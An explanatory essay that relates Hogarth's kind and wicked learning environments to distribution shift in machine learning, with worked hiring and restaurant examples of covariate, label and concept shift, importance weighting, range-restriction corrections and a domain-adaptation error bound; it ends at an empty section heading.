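# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments and Distribution Shift in Machine Learning

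## What are kind and wicked learning environments, and what is distribution shift?

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the set of conditions under which a person gains experience and finds out how past judgments turned out. The decision researcher Robin Hogarth called these environments kind when experience leads to sound judgment and wicked when it leads to confident mistakes. Machine learning, in which programs acquire their behavior from examples, has a related problem called distribution shift, where the cases a model is used on differ from those in its training data. Both ideas bear on how far a good record justifies trust in the next judgment.

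Hogarth's standard illustration of a wicked learning environment is a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, retold in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015). In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before diagnosing them, and the patients he picked out later fell ill. He didn't wash his hands, so his examinations were spreading the disease he predicted. What he learned about tongues was false, even though he had plenty of cases, quick results and a perfect record.

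### Two definitions of kind and wicked

Hogarth used this case in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, and his definition there turns on feedback, meaning whatever a person later finds out about the result of a judgment or an action. In a kind environment feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects outcomes to the judgments or actions that were right for them. In a wicked environment it is poor, misleading or missing. (Rittel and Webber's "wicked problems", a term from social planning for problems with shifting requirements and no clear stopping point, are a different idea.)

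The definition is part of a theory of intuition. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, distinguished a deliberate system of thought, which takes effort, from a tacit one, which is effortless and mostly unconscious. People learn a great deal through the tacit system, including how often things happen and which things tend to occur together. Because they don't notice that they are learning, they rarely ask whether the conditions were good for it. Accurate and timely feedback corrects tacit responses, but without it people can become very confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

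Hogarth (2003), in *Educar la intuición*, illustrated the contrast by comparing a weather forecaster with a doctor in a busy emergency room. The forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather, then sees whether the prediction was right, and has no influence on the outcome. The doctor usually sees only how a patient responds in the first minutes or hours, because the patient then goes home or moves to another ward. The doctor's treatment also affects the short-term outcome the doctor learns from. Even if both are equally knowledgeable, the forecaster is much better placed to develop trustworthy intuitions.

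Most work probably lies somewhere between these two, and Hogarth ran a small study to find out where. He recruited 24 executives, aged 30 to 45, and sent text messages to their phones four or five times a day at random moments, over four to ten working days. Each message asked them to fill in a short questionnaire about their latest decision. The executives had received feedback, or expected to, on about 65 percent of their decisions. Around 35 percent of the feedback took at least a week to arrive, and a good part of it was uninformative. Hogarth did not claim that the sample was representative. The executives were also reporting on their own feedback, and people cannot easily tell when feedback is misleading them; the New York physician, for example, would have reported that his was good.

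Hogarth pointed out in 2003 that experience can mislead people even when the feedback is sound. People who grow up in one culture learn its unspoken rules well, then move abroad and discover that the rules do not hold there. Their feedback at home was sound, but the sample of life they learned from did not represent life abroad.

Hogarth and colleagues later turned this observation into a general definition. Standard statistical inference assumes a single population. A researcher draws a random sample, calculates an average, and applies it to the population or to another sample from it. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people usually have to deal with two populations, because they learn in one setting, L (for learning), and apply the lesson in another, T (for target). Suppose a personnel manager has successfully used a test to pick out good workers in the past. The test's success this year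 depends on how closely the new applicants resemble the old ones, so the manager needs at least a rough idea of which group of people the test's record covers. An environment is kind when the information in L matches the information in T, and wicked when it does not. Hogarth and colleagues sort the possibilities into six patterns of match and mismatch.

An environment can be kind even if test scores track job performance only roughly, as long as the scatter is random. A systematic difference, such as a change in the applicant pool that the manager has not noticed, makes it wicked. Hogarth and colleagues accept that a very noisy kind environment may allow worse predictions than some wicked ones. A kind environment can also change over time. Someone who has lived through several winters can learn the cycle of the seasons, because the pattern of change is visible in L. The two-settings version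 has remained in use, and *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2016) applied it to what managers believe they have learned on the job.

The 2001 feedback definition and the 2015 match definition can classify the same learning environment differently. In much of the American South, "coke" can mean any soft drink, while in Boston it means the brand. A waiter who starts out in Georgia soon learns to answer an order for a coke with "What kind?", because customers correct any mistake within seconds. The Georgia restaurant is therefore about as kind as a learning environment gets under the feedback definition. If the waiter then takes a job in Boston and keeps asking the same question, it puzzles customers. Under the match definition, the Georgia restaurant was a wicked learning environment for the purpose of working in Boston.

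Georgia is the same in both verdicts. Under the match definition, kindness is a property of a pair of settings, so the same years of experience can be kind for one use and wicked for another. Under the feedback definition, an observer could tell whether Georgia is a kind environment by watching the waiter there, without knowing where the waiter would work next.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, when the cases match but the feedback is missing or inaccurate. Suppose next year's emergency patients have the same illnesses in the same proportions as last year's, so that L and T match as far as the patients go. A doctor who does not find out what became of most of them still cannot learn which diagnoses were wrong. A defender of the match definition can fairly answer that outcomes are part of the information too, so an L without outcomes fails to match a T in which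 outcomes matter. But this reply makes feedback one of the things that must match. The match definition needs the same addition to handle inaccurate feedback. If a supervisor consistently gives a trainee the wrong diagnosis for a certain rash, the trainee can see exactly the right mix of rashes and still come away misinformed.

It seems safest to call an environment kind only if L matches T apart from random error and the feedback is accurate. It is wicked if L and T differ systematically, or if feedback is missing or misleading. The waiter's environment is wicked only because L and T differ, and the emergency doctor's only because of the feedback. Distinguishing the two problems is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, just as better feedback in Georgia would not have helped the waiter in Boston.

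Hogarth and colleagues call a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate inference, but people in one can still weigh good information badly. Knowing the type of environment helps identify the cause of an error. If judgments go wrong in a kind environment, the fault lies with the person, whereas in a wicked one the structure of the task may be enough to explain the error.

### When there is little to learn

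An environment can have accurate feedback and a perfect match between L and T yet produce no skill, because it contains little to learn. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives the clearest treatment of this problem. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were remarkably good. They set out to find when a professional's intuition deserves trust, expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed.

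They start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship to what the person is trying to judge. It also requires an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

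People can learn to use valid cues without being able to name them. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew out a range of signs. Some were absent from the medical and nursing literature of the time, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues were valid, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them.

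The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while estimates for chess masters run as high as 10,000 hours. Insufficient practice can also look much like a mismatch between L and T. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. Buildings show signs before they collapse, so the environment has valid cues, but these firefighters have had no chance to learn the signs that matter in this building.

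The validity of an environment is how reliably its available cues predict the outcome. Kahneman and Klein put the validity of predicting individual stocks' future value close to zero, because if public information could predict a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. They say the same of long-term political forecasts, citing Philip Tetlock's long study of experts, who did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. A high-validity environment can still involve a good deal of luck. Poker counts as high-validity because a skilled player reliably finds better bets, even though many of those bets lose.

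Low validity and wickedness are easy to confuse because both lead to poor judgment. In a low-validity environment there is little to learn, while in a wicked one people learn the wrong thing, though there may be plenty to learn. Kahneman and Klein distinguish the two, using Hogarth's term "wicked" only for environments whose observable regularities mislead. They also think that people are normally good at finding simple, valid cues, given enough experience and fast feedback, and name wicked environments as the exception.

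Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that an analyst calls the direction of a stock correctly 51 percent of the time in practice and 51 percent of the time when real money is at stake. The analyst has learned almost nothing, and an honest tally from the practice period would have revealed as much. Now suppose that a personnel manager's favorite test picked good workers 85 percent of the time among past applicants and picks them 60 percent of the time among the new ones. The manager is doing better than the analyst in absolute terms. But the manager's own records gave no warning of the fall, and more records of the same kind would only have made the figure of 85 percent look firmer. Low validity shows up as a poor level of performance in both settings, whereas a mismatch shows up as a gap between them. (With misleading feedback even the gap can vanish from view, as it did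 for the physician.)

Kahneman had met the first kind of case as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistical feedback from the officer school indicated that the assessments had negligible validity. The feedback was sound, so by that measure the environment was not wicked, yet he remained confident in each new case. He later coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for this confidence.

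That story is also a reason for caution about the distinction, because people in low-validity environments do not reliably realize that they have learned nothing. Some will be right by luck for a while, and Kahneman and Klein warn that these people are prone to an illusion of skill. An expert's confidence may therefore come from valid cues and good practice, from a wicked environment, or from a lucky run in an unpredictable one, and it will feel much the same to the expert in each case. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to assess a judgment is to examine the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

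Later writers have not always kept the terms separate. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, a paper on how sports organizations choose athletes, credits the distinction between kind and wicked environments to Kahneman and Klein and lists noisy feedback as a feature of wicked ones. Under the 2015 definition, noise alone does not make an environment wicked. Sport selection may well be wicked for other reasons, since athletes who are not selected often lose the chance to show what they could have done. Hogarth and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent. One of their examples of a wicked environment involves a manager who predicts job performance from physical appearance, where the problem is that the cue has no validity.

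### Training, testing and deployment

The waiter's move from Georgia to Boston has a close counterpart in software. A restaurant chain might want a program that takes spoken orders and, when a customer says "coke", either asks which drink they want or sends for a Coca-Cola. Programmers could write the rules by hand, but in machine learning they collect examples instead. In this case, the examples are thousands of recorded orders, each labeled with the correct response. The recording is the input, and the correct response is the output the program should learn to produce.

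During training, the program, or model, learns from these examples. The model has many adjustable values, called parameters. A training procedure runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its responses are from the labels, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce this error, called the loss. It repeats this many times, searching for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small.

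A small loss on those examples proves little, since a model with enough parameters could memorize them. Developers therefore keep some of the recordings out of training. Testing means running the finished model on this held-out set and counting its mistakes. Deployment comes afterwards, when the model handles orders from real customers, usually with nobody there to supply the correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of a deep-learning textbook, gives the example of a cat detector inside a cat door. The makers train it on many pictures of cats and dogs, install it in a customer's house, and never update it.

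We need the idea of a data distribution to explain what a good test score lets us expect in deployment. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible combination of input and correct output, so it describes both how often each case occurs and which answers go with it. In the textbook's notation, it is *p*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input and *y* the label. The distribution for the Georgia restaurants includes how often orders contain the word "coke" and the fact that "ask which kind" is very often the right response to those orders.

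What the restaurant chain cares about is the model's average loss over all the orders it could ever receive, each weighted by its probability. Statisticians call this quantity the risk. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has all the orders. With *n* recorded cases, a developer can compute the ordinary average instead:

(1/*n*) × [loss on case 1 + loss on case 2 + … + loss on case *n*]

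If the cases are a random sample from the distribution, and the model has not trained on them, this average is a fair estimate of the risk, and it gets closer as *n* grows. Suppose the model handles 950 of 1,000 held-out Georgia orders correctly. Its true accuracy is then very likely within about 1.5 percentage points of 95 percent. With 10,000 held-out orders and the same score, the margin would be less than half a point.

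That precision applies only to Georgia. If the chain deploys the model in Boston, the held-out orders are no longer a sample of the orders to come, so the calculation is no longer valid. Suppose one order in five contains the word "coke" and the model is 95 percent accurate on every kind of order in Georgia. If it gets every "coke" order wrong in Boston but does as well as before on the rest, its accuracy there will be 95 percent of four-fifths, or 76 percent. The model hasn't changed since it passed the test, and every label in its training data was correct. A larger test set from Georgia would have made the developers more certain of the 95 percent figure but would not have helped them predict the drop in Boston.

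Distribution shift occurs when the distribution of the training data, which the textbook writes as *p*<sub>S</sub>(*x*, *y*), differs from the distribution of the data the model is later used on, *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*, *y*). The difference may come from a change of place, as when a company builds a search engine for the American market and launches it in Britain, or from the passage of time, as when a shop's recommendation system works well all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. Either the mix of cases or the right answers to them can change, with different consequences.

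Distribution shift resembles a mismatch between L, the setting where learning takes place, and T, the target setting where it is applied. Hogarth and colleagues noticed the connection, remarking that statisticians and machine-learning experts know that results from a sample need not generalize and have developed techniques for testing predictions out of sample. However, a held-out test usually takes its cases from the same collection as the training data, so it belongs to L. It catches a model that has memorized its examples, but developers need cases from T itself to detect whether the collection differs from T.

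The textbook describes a version of this error with road images. Labeled photographs are expensive, so a company that wanted to detect the roadside for a self-driving car added artificial images from a video-game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to look for that texture.

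The gap between training data and real use can exist from the moment the data are collected. The textbook gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood donated by university students as the healthy comparison group. A model could separate the two groups with near-perfect accuracy, but they also differed in age, hormone levels, physical activity, diet and alcohol consumption. Any of these differences would be enough to distinguish a student from an elderly patient, yet healthy and sick men in a clinic would be unlikely to differ in these ways. Testing the model on held-back samples would not have exposed the problem, because those samples would have come from the same patients and students. Standard corrections were unlikely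 to fix the problem, and the company had wasted a significant sum of money.

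## How do the six cases of match and mismatch translate into machine-learning terms?

The waiter's question failed in Boston because the right response to the same words had changed. The start-up's blood test had a different flaw, since the men who visit a clinic would not have resembled the students in its data. Statisticians separate these two problems by splitting a distribution into factors. If *x* is a job applicant's test score and *y* is how well that person would do the job, then

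*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* ∣ *x*)

The first factor is how common each score is. The second is how likely each level of performance is among people with that score (the bar means "given"). The same distribution also equals *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* ∣ *y*), which is how common each level of performance is times how likely each score is among people who perform at that level.

The main kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency, so *p*(*x*) differs between L and T while *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the blood test as an extreme example. In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. In concept shift, *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) changes, as it did for the waiter. The textbook's rule of thumb is to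 assume covariate shift when the input causes the outcome and label shift when the outcome causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Label shift also changes the right prediction for a given input. Suppose 80 percent of good workers pass a test and 20 percent of poor workers do. If half of applicants would make good workers, 80 percent of those who pass are good. If only a fifth would, the pass rates for good and poor workers stay the same, but only half of those who pass are good.

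### Cases A to F

Hogarth and colleagues illustrate all six cases with the personnel manager's hiring test. In terms of distributions, the cases come out roughly as follows.

| Case | Hiring example | Distributions | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. L and T match | Scores predict performance perfectly | Same *p*(*x*, *y*); one possible *y* for each *x* | None |
| B. L and T match approximately | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Same *p*(*x*, *y*); several possible *y* for each *x* | None (noise) |
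| C. L lies inside T | The company hires nobody who scores below 10, so it never sees how they perform | *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) = 0 for some *x* that occur in T; same *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | Covariate shift, with part of T missing from L |
| D. T lies inside L | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know | *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) = 0 for some *x* that occur in L; same *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | Covariate shift |
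| E. L and T partly overlap | People who get the job receive special treatment, such as excellent mentors, that raises their performance | Different *p*(*y* ∣ *x*), often with a different *p*(*x*) too | Concept shift, often mixed with covariate shift |
| F. L and T have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance | *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) = *p*(*y*) in both settings | None |

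Cases A and B are the kind environments, and no distribution changes in either. Case B has two sources of randomness. Past applicants differ by chance from future ones, and this difference shrinks as the manager sees more applicants. Applicants with the same score also perform differently, and no amount of experience removes this variation.

Hogarth and colleagues also use case C for survivorship bias. For example, people overestimate a new venture's chance of success because failed entrepreneurs disappear from view. Here, the outcome determines which cases go missing, whereas in the hiring example the input (a low score) does. If 100 people open restaurants on the same business plan and 30 of the restaurants survive, anyone who studies only the survivors will find that the plan always works. The *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) in L is then wrong even for plans that L contains, so this version of case C,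 unlike the hiring example, is not covariate shift.

Case D is also ambiguous, because it could be described as covariate shift or label shift. In the paper's example, a local university has lowered its admission standards, so the applicant pool no longer includes highly qualified graduates. This is covariate shift if we treat it as a change in who takes the test. But a test score doesn't cause good performance; ability presumably causes both. A drop in the number of able applicants could therefore act more like label shift, with a given score predicting worse performance than it used to.

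In machine learning, case E corresponds to a model that learns from people who received some treatment and then makes predictions about people who have not. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die, but the hospital often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The developers wanted the model to help decide whom to admit, before anyone had received that care, and for asthma patients at that stage its prediction was dangerously wrong. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that if the records had shown who went to intensive care, a model could have used this as another input, and the relation between all the inputs and death would have held under a different admission policy. Whether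 a change counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on what the data include.

Hogarth and colleagues say they have not explicitly considered environments that change over time, but they suggest that such an environment is probably a case E, unless it changes in a learnable cycle such as the seasons. In distribution terms, a model that predicts ice-cream sales from the day of the week alone will face concept shift every spring. If it also has the month as an input and has seen a few full years, next spring's data will be another draw from the distribution it learned.

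Case F has no single counterpart because it can be read in three ways. Its diagram shows two separate circles, which would normally mean that no input in T ever occurs in L, an extreme form of case C. Its example, however, describes a cue with no validity in either setting, which is not a shift at all. Under the third reading, the circles contain pairs of inputs and correct answers, so L and T have nothing in common when every answer has flipped. The textbook describes a world in which all cats are suddenly called dogs and all dogs cats. Nobody could detect this change from pictures of the animals alone, because the pictures would look the same as before.

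A more general difficulty is that circles show which elements L and T contain but not how often each occurs. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) finds the same ambiguity in the word "representative", which can mean that a sample covers every group or that it contains the groups in the right proportions. Suppose developers train an image classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, then release it where some of those categories are far more common than others. L and T contain the same categories, so their circles match perfectly, but their distributions differ. Such shifts in proportions are probably among the most common in machine learning, and none of the six cases describes them exactly. Case D is the closest, since a shift in proportions becomes Case D when some of the proportions fall to zero.

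### Reweighting past cases

Hogarth and colleagues say it is unclear how people should correct for missing observations (case C) or an unrepresentative learning set (case D). If the shift in case D is covariate shift, a statistical method called importance weighting can correct for it. Shimodaira set out the theory in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

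The derivation takes one step. Let loss(*x*) be a model's average loss on applicants with score *x*. Under covariate shift it is the same in L and T, because people with the same score perform equally well in both. The model's average loss in T is the sum, over all scores, of *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) × loss(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) gives

sum of *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) × loss(*x*) = sum of *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) × *w*(*x*) × loss(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)

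The right-hand side is an average over L in which each case counts *w*(*x*) times. With *n* past cases, a developer can therefore estimate the loss in T, or train a model to reduce it, using

(1/*n*) × [*w*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × loss on case 1 + … + *w*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) × loss on case *n*]

The same weights work for any other average, such as the share of applicants who do well. Suppose a company once hired all 400 of its applicants. Of the 100 with low scores, 20 did well; of the 200 with middling scores, 100 did; and of the 100 with high scores, 80 did. Now high scorers stop applying, as in case D, so a third of the new applicants have low scores and two-thirds have middling ones. The weight is 1/3 ÷ 1/4 = 4/3 for low scorers, 2/3 ÷ 1/2 = 4/3 for middling scorers, and zero for high scorers. The weighted number of successes is 4/3 × (20 + 100) = 160 out of 400, so the company should expect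 40 percent of its new applicants to do well if it hires them all, compared with 50 percent before. That is correct, since a third of the new applicants have a 20 percent chance of doing well and the rest have a 50 percent chance.

In case C the calculation fails. Suppose the company has hired only the 200 middling and 100 high scorers, of whom 180 did well, and wants to know how many would do well if it hired from the whole pool, a quarter of whom have low scores. The weight for both groups in its records is 3/4, so the weighted number of successes is 3/4 × 180 = 135 out of 300, or 45 percent. The weight for low scorers would be 1/4 divided by zero, because the records contain none. Low scorers could add between 0 and 25 percentage points, so the success rate for the whole pool lies between 45 and 70 percent. Hiring another 3,000 people by the same rule would not narrow that range.

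Importance weighting works only if the support of T, the set of cases that have a nonzero chance of occurring in it, lies inside the support of L. Even then, it can be unreliable where *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) is very small. If low scorers made up one in 1,000 past applicants and make up a quarter of the new ones, each past low scorer gets a weight of 250, and one who happened to do well can distort the whole estimate. The textbook suggests capping the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

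The largest weight also limits how much covariate shift can harm an uncorrected model. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard result that a model's excess error in T (its error beyond that of the best possible predictor) is at most its excess error in L times the largest weight. In the example of case D, the excess error could grow by at most a third. In case C there is no largest weight, so the result gives no limit.

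To find the weights, a developer needs inputs from T but not outcomes. The usual method is to mix equal numbers of cases from L and T and train a program to tell them apart. If the program estimates a 75 percent probability that an applicant comes from T, that applicant's weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

For label shift, the weights are *p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*) / *p*<sub>L</sub>(*y*). The test described earlier shows how to find them without knowing the outcomes in T. Good workers pass at a rate of 80 percent and poor workers at 20 percent, so when half the applicants would make good workers, 50 percent of applicants pass. If the overall pass rate drops to 32 percent and the rates for good and poor workers stay the same, the share *g* of good workers must satisfy 0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.32, so *g* is 0.2. This inference is valid only if each type of worker still passes as often as before, because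 a harder test could also have lowered the overall pass rate.

Weighting training examples by their inputs alone cannot correct concept shift. A restaurant chain could count each Georgia order for a "coke" ten times or leave those orders out, but neither would change their labels, which reflect what "coke" means in Georgia.

### When a model doesn't need the weights

Covariate shift does no harm to a model that has *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) right for every *x*. A new mix of applicants changes how often the model makes each prediction, but the predictions are still correct. In practice, however, training on L alone may not produce such a model.

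A model fitted on one mix of *x* values can also suit another if it is well specified, which means that some setting of its parameters gives the true *p*(*y* ∣ *x*). Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. The true setting has the lowest expected loss at each value of *x*, so it also has the lowest average loss under any mix of values. Shimodaira had already shown that, with enough data, the ordinary unweighted fit is the best choice for a well-specified model, whereas a misspecified model needs the weights. A straight line fitted to a curve, the usual example of misspecification, has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights make it less wrong where T has most of its cases.

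Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended Shimodaira's result to limited data. They proved that for a broad range of well-specified models, no method can beat the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, even when the ratio *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) has no upper limit. A well-specified model can therefore work in some versions of case C, where importance weighting fails.

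Hiring is a good case for checking this, because psychologists have long known that selection distorts the apparent value of a test. In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) calculated the effect for a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that all the points on a scatter plot lie on a rising line.) If the employer hires only the top 20 percent of scorers, the correlation among those hired falls to 0.26.

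We can recompute that figure. Put scores and performance on scales where the average applicant is at 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. On these scales the slope of the line that best predicts performance from score equals the correlation, so

performance = 0.5 × score + other influences

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Scores account for 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in performance, which leaves 0.75 for the other influences. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 20 percent are those above 0.84, and the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.468, which makes the variance 0.219. Hiring by score alone does not affect the other influences. Among the people hired, then:

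- variance of performance = 0.25 × 0.219 + 0.75 = 0.805
- standard deviation of performance = √0.805 = 0.897
- correlation = 0.5 × 0.468 / 0.897 = 0.26

The slope in the last line is still 0.5. A manager who looks at the correlation between scores and performance among current staff will conclude that the test is nearly useless, because it accounts for only about 7 percent of the variance in their performance. Among applicants it accounts for 25 percent. A straight-line regression fitted to the same staff will have a slope of about 0.5 and correctly predict that applicants who score one standard deviation below average would perform half a standard deviation below average, although the company has never hired anyone who scored that low.

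The manager could even prefer a worse test. Dunbar and Linn included a second measure that the employer did not use in hiring, and its correlation with performance is 0.45 among all applicants. Among the top 20 percent on the first test, the second measure's correlation is 0.32 and the first test's is 0.26, so the second measure looks better.

The regression's narrow experience does make its predictions less accurate. Ge and colleagues show that the error depends on how well the cases in L determine the parameters that matter in T. For a straight line fitted to the top 20 percent of applicants and used on all of them, their formula gives about 14.5, compared with 2 for a line fitted to a random sample. The company would need roughly seven times as many records to predict equally well.

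The regression's success also depends on two assumptions, and the company may not be able to tell from its own records if either is false. One is that the relationship is a straight line across all scores, including those below the hiring cutoff. Suppose that performance rises with test scores up to 10 points and is level after that. A flat line will perfectly fit the records of a company that hires only people above 10, but it will wrongly predict that an applicant with 2 points will do as well as one with 12.

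Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) maintains that misspecification does occur in practice. But even a model flexible enough to represent the true relationship may not learn it. If L has no data below 10 points, a curve that drops there and a line that stays level fit L equally well, so L can't be used to tell which is right. Ge and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the training loss has a unique minimum, which is a strong assumption for a very large model.

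The other assumption is that the employer selected only on the score. Dunbar and Linn consider a test that has a correlation of 0.60 with performance and an employer who keeps the top half. The slope among those kept is still 0.60 if the employer keeps the top half by score, but it falls to about 0.28 if the employer keeps the top half by performance. Even selecting on a third measure that has a correlation of 0.90 with the test lowers the slope, to about 0.53. Real employers also rely on interviews and hunches that they don't record. Someone hired despite a poor score probably had something else to recommend them, so low scorers on the staff perform better than low scorers in general. As a result, *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) in L differs from *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) in T, even though nobody's performance has changed.

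Psychologists can correct the correlation itself with a formula that Karl Pearson published in 1903. If *r* is the correlation among those hired and *u* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired, the correlation among all applicants is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.26 and *u* = 1 / 0.468 = 2.14, this gives 0.50 again. According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the correction is exact when the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter at every score and selection depends on the score alone. The correction also requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which researchers often don't have.

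Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers across their field had corrected wrongly for this gap in the data. Many studies give a new test to employees whom the employer chose by other means. Such hiring hardly narrows the spread of scores on the new test. Even if the old method and the new test correlate at 0.50, the highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between two different methods, the spread shrinks by no more than about 10 percent unless the employer is extremely selective. Yet researchers had applied large corrections, taken from studies in which the employer had hired by the test itself. Removing the excess lowered the estimated average validity of many selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20. Sackett and colleagues say that they had made the same mistake in their own research.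 Whereas a manager who makes no correction underrates tests, these researchers had overrated them because they were wrong about how their L had come to differ from T.

### How much can a mismatch cost?

Hogarth and colleagues describe kindness as a matter of degree, but they say they intend only to classify environments, and offer no way to measure the mismatch. A manager who correctly identifies a situation as case D still doesn't know whether to expect slightly worse predictions or useless ones.

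Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the damage. Their result applies to yes-or-no predictions. Let *h* be the rule that a model has learned, and let *H* be the set of all rules that it could have learned. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows, the limit is

error of *h* in T ≤ error of *h* in L + ½*d* + λ

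The error in L is the ordinary error rate, which a developer can estimate from held-out cases. The second term measures how much the input distributions differ, but only in ways that matter to rules in *H*. Any two rules in *H* disagree at some rate in L and at some rate in T, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in L and error in T that any single rule in *H* achieves.

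The proof compares *h* with this best joint rule. In T, the error of *h* is at most the error of the joint rule plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in T exceeds their rate in L by at most ½*d*. In L, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors in L. Combining these three inequalities gives the limit.

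At the company that had never hired a low scorer, for example, low scorers make up a quarter of the applicants and none of the records. If *H* contains two rules that disagree about every low scorer and agree about everyone else, they disagree in 0 percent of cases in L and 25 percent in T, so ½*d* is at least 0.25. The range that the weighted estimate left open, from 45 to 70 percent, is also 25 percentage points wide.

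Developers can estimate *d* without knowing any outcomes in T. As with importance weights, they train a program to tell inputs in L from inputs in T, and the better it does, the larger *d* must be. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews. They trained separate models to tell positive reviews from negative ones for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, then used each model on reviews of clothing. The easier it was to distinguish a product's reviews from clothing reviews, the more mistakes the model trained on that product made. However, the limit was not useful as a numerical guarantee here, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was more than one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

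Concept shift affects λ. Suppose the restaurant chain's customers in Georgia and Boston use the same words equally often, with "coke" in one order out of five. The inputs then have the same distribution, so *d* is zero. But if the right response to "coke" is always to ask which kind in Georgia and never to ask in Boston, any rule must get those orders wrong in one place or the other. A rule that gets every other order right still has a combined error of 0.20, so λ is 0.20. With an error of 0.05 in Georgia, the limit for Boston is 0.05 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.25, compared with an actual error of 0.24 in the earlier example. In the textbook's world of swapped cats and dogs, every rule is right in one setting exactly where it is wrong in the other, so λ equals 1 and the limit is useless.

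A large λ doesn't prove concept shift, because *H* may contain no good rule. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the correct answers are the same in both settings and *H* includes the rule that gives them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that making the inputs from L and T look more alike may not be enough when no rule does well on both.

Unlabeled inputs from T give no information about λ, because λ depends on which answers are correct there. Words of praise tend to be positive whatever the product, so Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small and ignored it in their experiment. They also point out that anyone with enough labeled cases from T to estimate λ accurately could train a model on those cases directly. A rough check needs far fewer labels. If the restaurant chain had someone label 50 orders from Boston, it would expect to find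 about 12 mistakes, compared with two or three in 50 orders from Georgia.

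## What happens when the learner's own actions shape the feedback?

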